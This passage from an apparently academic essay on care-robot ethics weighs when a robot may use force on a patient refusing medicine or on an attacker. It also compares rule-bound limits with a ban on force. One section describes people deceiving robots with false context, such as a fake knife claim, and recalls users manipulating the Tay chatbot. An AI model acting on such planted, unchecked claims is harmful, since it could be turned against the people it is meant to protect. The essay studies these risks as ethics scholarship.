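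The study provides good examples but is weak evidence of how carers in general behave. Managers chose the six staff members and may have picked their best. The staff also believed they had no legal right to use coercion, although Norwegian law permits it after a formal decision. Their reluctance to use force may therefore partly reflect a mistake about the law.

### Three refusals and the same questions

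Suppose Annie refuses tablets for a mild illness and understands what may happen. In another version of the story, she is already acutely psychotic and refuses because she thinks the tablets are poison. The same questions apply to both versions and to the man in the corridor:

| Question | Annie, mild illness | Annie, acute psychosis | The man in the corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is at risk? | Annie | Annie, and possibly others | The woman |
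| Does the refusal settle the matter? | Yes | Probably not, but a clinician should check | No, because he cannot refuse on her behalf |
| How bad is the harm, how soon, and can anyone undo it? | A nuisance, over weeks, mostly reversible | Serious, over hours or days, perhaps lasting | Possibly fatal, within minutes |
| Can a person take over in time? | Yes | Yes | No |
| What is the mildest response that would work and fits the robot's role? | Explain and ask once more | Stay with her and fetch a nurse | Stand between them, and hold him if that fails |
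| When should the robot stop? | When she says no again | When the nurse takes over | When he is no longer dangerous or someone takes over |

The answers in the man's case differ from those in Annie's from the start, because he is endangering someone else. The two versions of Annie's case differ on whether her refusal is enough to decide what the robot should do, but the robot does not force the tablets on her in either. Her psychosis may make her refusal invalid, but the tablets can wait for the nurse.

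Now suppose Annie is psychotic and opens a fourth-floor window because she believes she can fly. She may die within seconds, before any nurse could reach her. The robot should stand in front of the window, and hold her if she gets past the robot. The public rejected restraint in surveys about refused medicine, but those surveys are weak evidence of what people would think in this case.

If the illness in the first version were fatal instead of mild, the robot would explain more carefully, offer to ring Annie's sister and make any report Annie knew it would make, but it would not use force. In the corridor, changing a single fact can rule force out. If two guards arrive and take hold of the man, the robot should let go of him, even though he is still as angry and the woman was in just as much danger a minute ago.

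### Lies, mistakes and excuses

A robot that responds to context gives people a reason to fake that context. The man in the corridor can gasp that he can't breathe, or shout that the woman has a knife. The lie about the knife is particularly dangerous because a robot that restrains attackers might hold the woman for him, while a robot with a blanket veto would just stand still. Alaieri and Vellino recall how Twitter users got Microsoft's chatbot Tay to make racist remarks, and warn that people could fool self-driving cars into harming others.

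A robot can't be expected to detect every lie, so it should leave people little to gain by lying. For instance, if the robot stays between the man and the woman when it loosens its arms, he gains little by pretending that he can't breathe. A claim that the robot hasn't checked can be enough to justify a mild response, such as calling for help, but never to justify holding someone. Before the robot restrains the woman, it should itself have seen her attack someone with the knife.

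Honest mistakes are harder to guard against. *The Contextual Nature of Cognition and Dancy's Moral Particularism* raises the worry that, if reasons shift with context, we might not notice when the context changes, or might miss a crucial aspect of the situation. For example, a passer-by might be giving chest compressions to a woman who has collapsed. A robot coming round the corner sees a man pushing down violently on a woman who is not resisting, and she may die if it pulls him away.

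More questions also mean more chances to go wrong. If a robot answered each of the six questions in the table correctly 95% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all six right only about 74% of the time. Many of these errors would be harmless, since a robot that misjudges how soon a nurse can come may still do the right thing. But because errors are this likely, a robot should not go straight from its own reading of a scene to holding someone when it has time for a milder response. If the robot had asked the passer-by what he was doing, for example, he would have told it to call an ambulance.

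Context can also become an excuse. Dancy calls this special pleading, where people persuade themselves that their own case is an exception. The robot may have nothing to gain from an excuse, but an understaffed hospital does. It could set the robot to treat "agitated" patients differently and then label nearly everyone who refuses as agitated. Even well-meant settings can have a similar effect. Slavkovik and colleagues suggest that a car might stop letting people drive at night after too many accidents under human control. If those were other people's accidents, a careful driver could no longer drive her own car at night because of them. A care robot could similarly become stricter with Annie because other patients had fallen.

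Dancy's remedy is to look at the case again as closely as possible. His critics think this is too much to expect of people, and it is even less realistic to expect it of a hospital that saves money by not looking. Chappell defends rules that stop the search for exceptions, the kind people express by saying "End of story". The robot needs a rule like that for the tablets: it never forces medicine on a capable adult for her own good, whatever else is true.

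Elsewhere, unlisted facts could make the robot do less than its rules permit, but never more. If the robot noticed something strange about the man kneeling over the woman, it could hold back and ask, even if nobody had listed first aid as an exception. It could not invent a new reason to hold Annie. The robot would therefore fail to help in some emergencies that nobody had foreseen, but an owner could no longer justify force with a fact he discovered afterwards.

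### Robots that cannot use force

A simpler solution is to not let robots use physical force at all. A robot that cannot hold people will never restrain the wrong person, even if it misreads the scene or somebody lies to it. Annie could be sure, without knowing its rules, that it would never hold her down.

There is also a numerical reason to prefer this solution where refusals are common and attacks are rare. To take invented figures, suppose a robot in a care home meets 1,000 refusals for every attack, and wrongly responds to one refusal in 200 with force. For every victim it has a chance to protect, it will use force on five people it should have left alone. Even if it made that mistake only once in 1,000 refusals, it would wrongly use force on one person for each victim it might save.

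A ban would not remove all forced treatment. A robot without arms can still lock a door through the home's control system, make threats, or report Annie to people who then hold her down, so the ban has to cover doors and threats as well. The ban is also less secure in a robot that lifts patients, because the robot needs strong arms and only its software would stop it from using them on someone who refuses.

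The wording of a ban on force also matters. A ban on all force would stop a robot from pulling a distracted pedestrian out of the way of a car, although she hasn't refused help and would almost certainly be grateful. If the ban covered only force against people who refuse, the robot could save the pedestrian, but it would have to let Annie, who is psychotic, push past it to the window.

The woman in the corridor would lose some protection under either ban. The robot could still sound an alarm, ring the police and stand between her and the man. That might stop some attackers, but a determined man could walk round the robot, and it could then do nothing more to stop him. Defenders of the ban can say that she is no worse off than she would be without a robot. She could fairly answer that the designer could have let the robot protect her and chose not to.

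Allowing force only where no person can arrive in time would limit it to the situations where it is most useful, but also where nobody can correct the robot's mistakes. A robot in a hospital has little need to hold anyone, because staff can come quickly. But if a man attacked a woman in a flat with nobody else nearby, a robot that mistook her for the attacker could hold her for as long as he wanted.

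For now, the ban on force against people who refuse is the better choice in hospitals and care homes. In private homes the choice is closer, and it depends on whether a robot can reliably tell an attacker from someone giving first aid or defending herself. Nobody should give it permission to hold people until trials have shown that it can make this distinction. The seller must also make clear what the robot will not do, because a woman who expects it to hold her husband back may stay in a flat she would otherwise have left.
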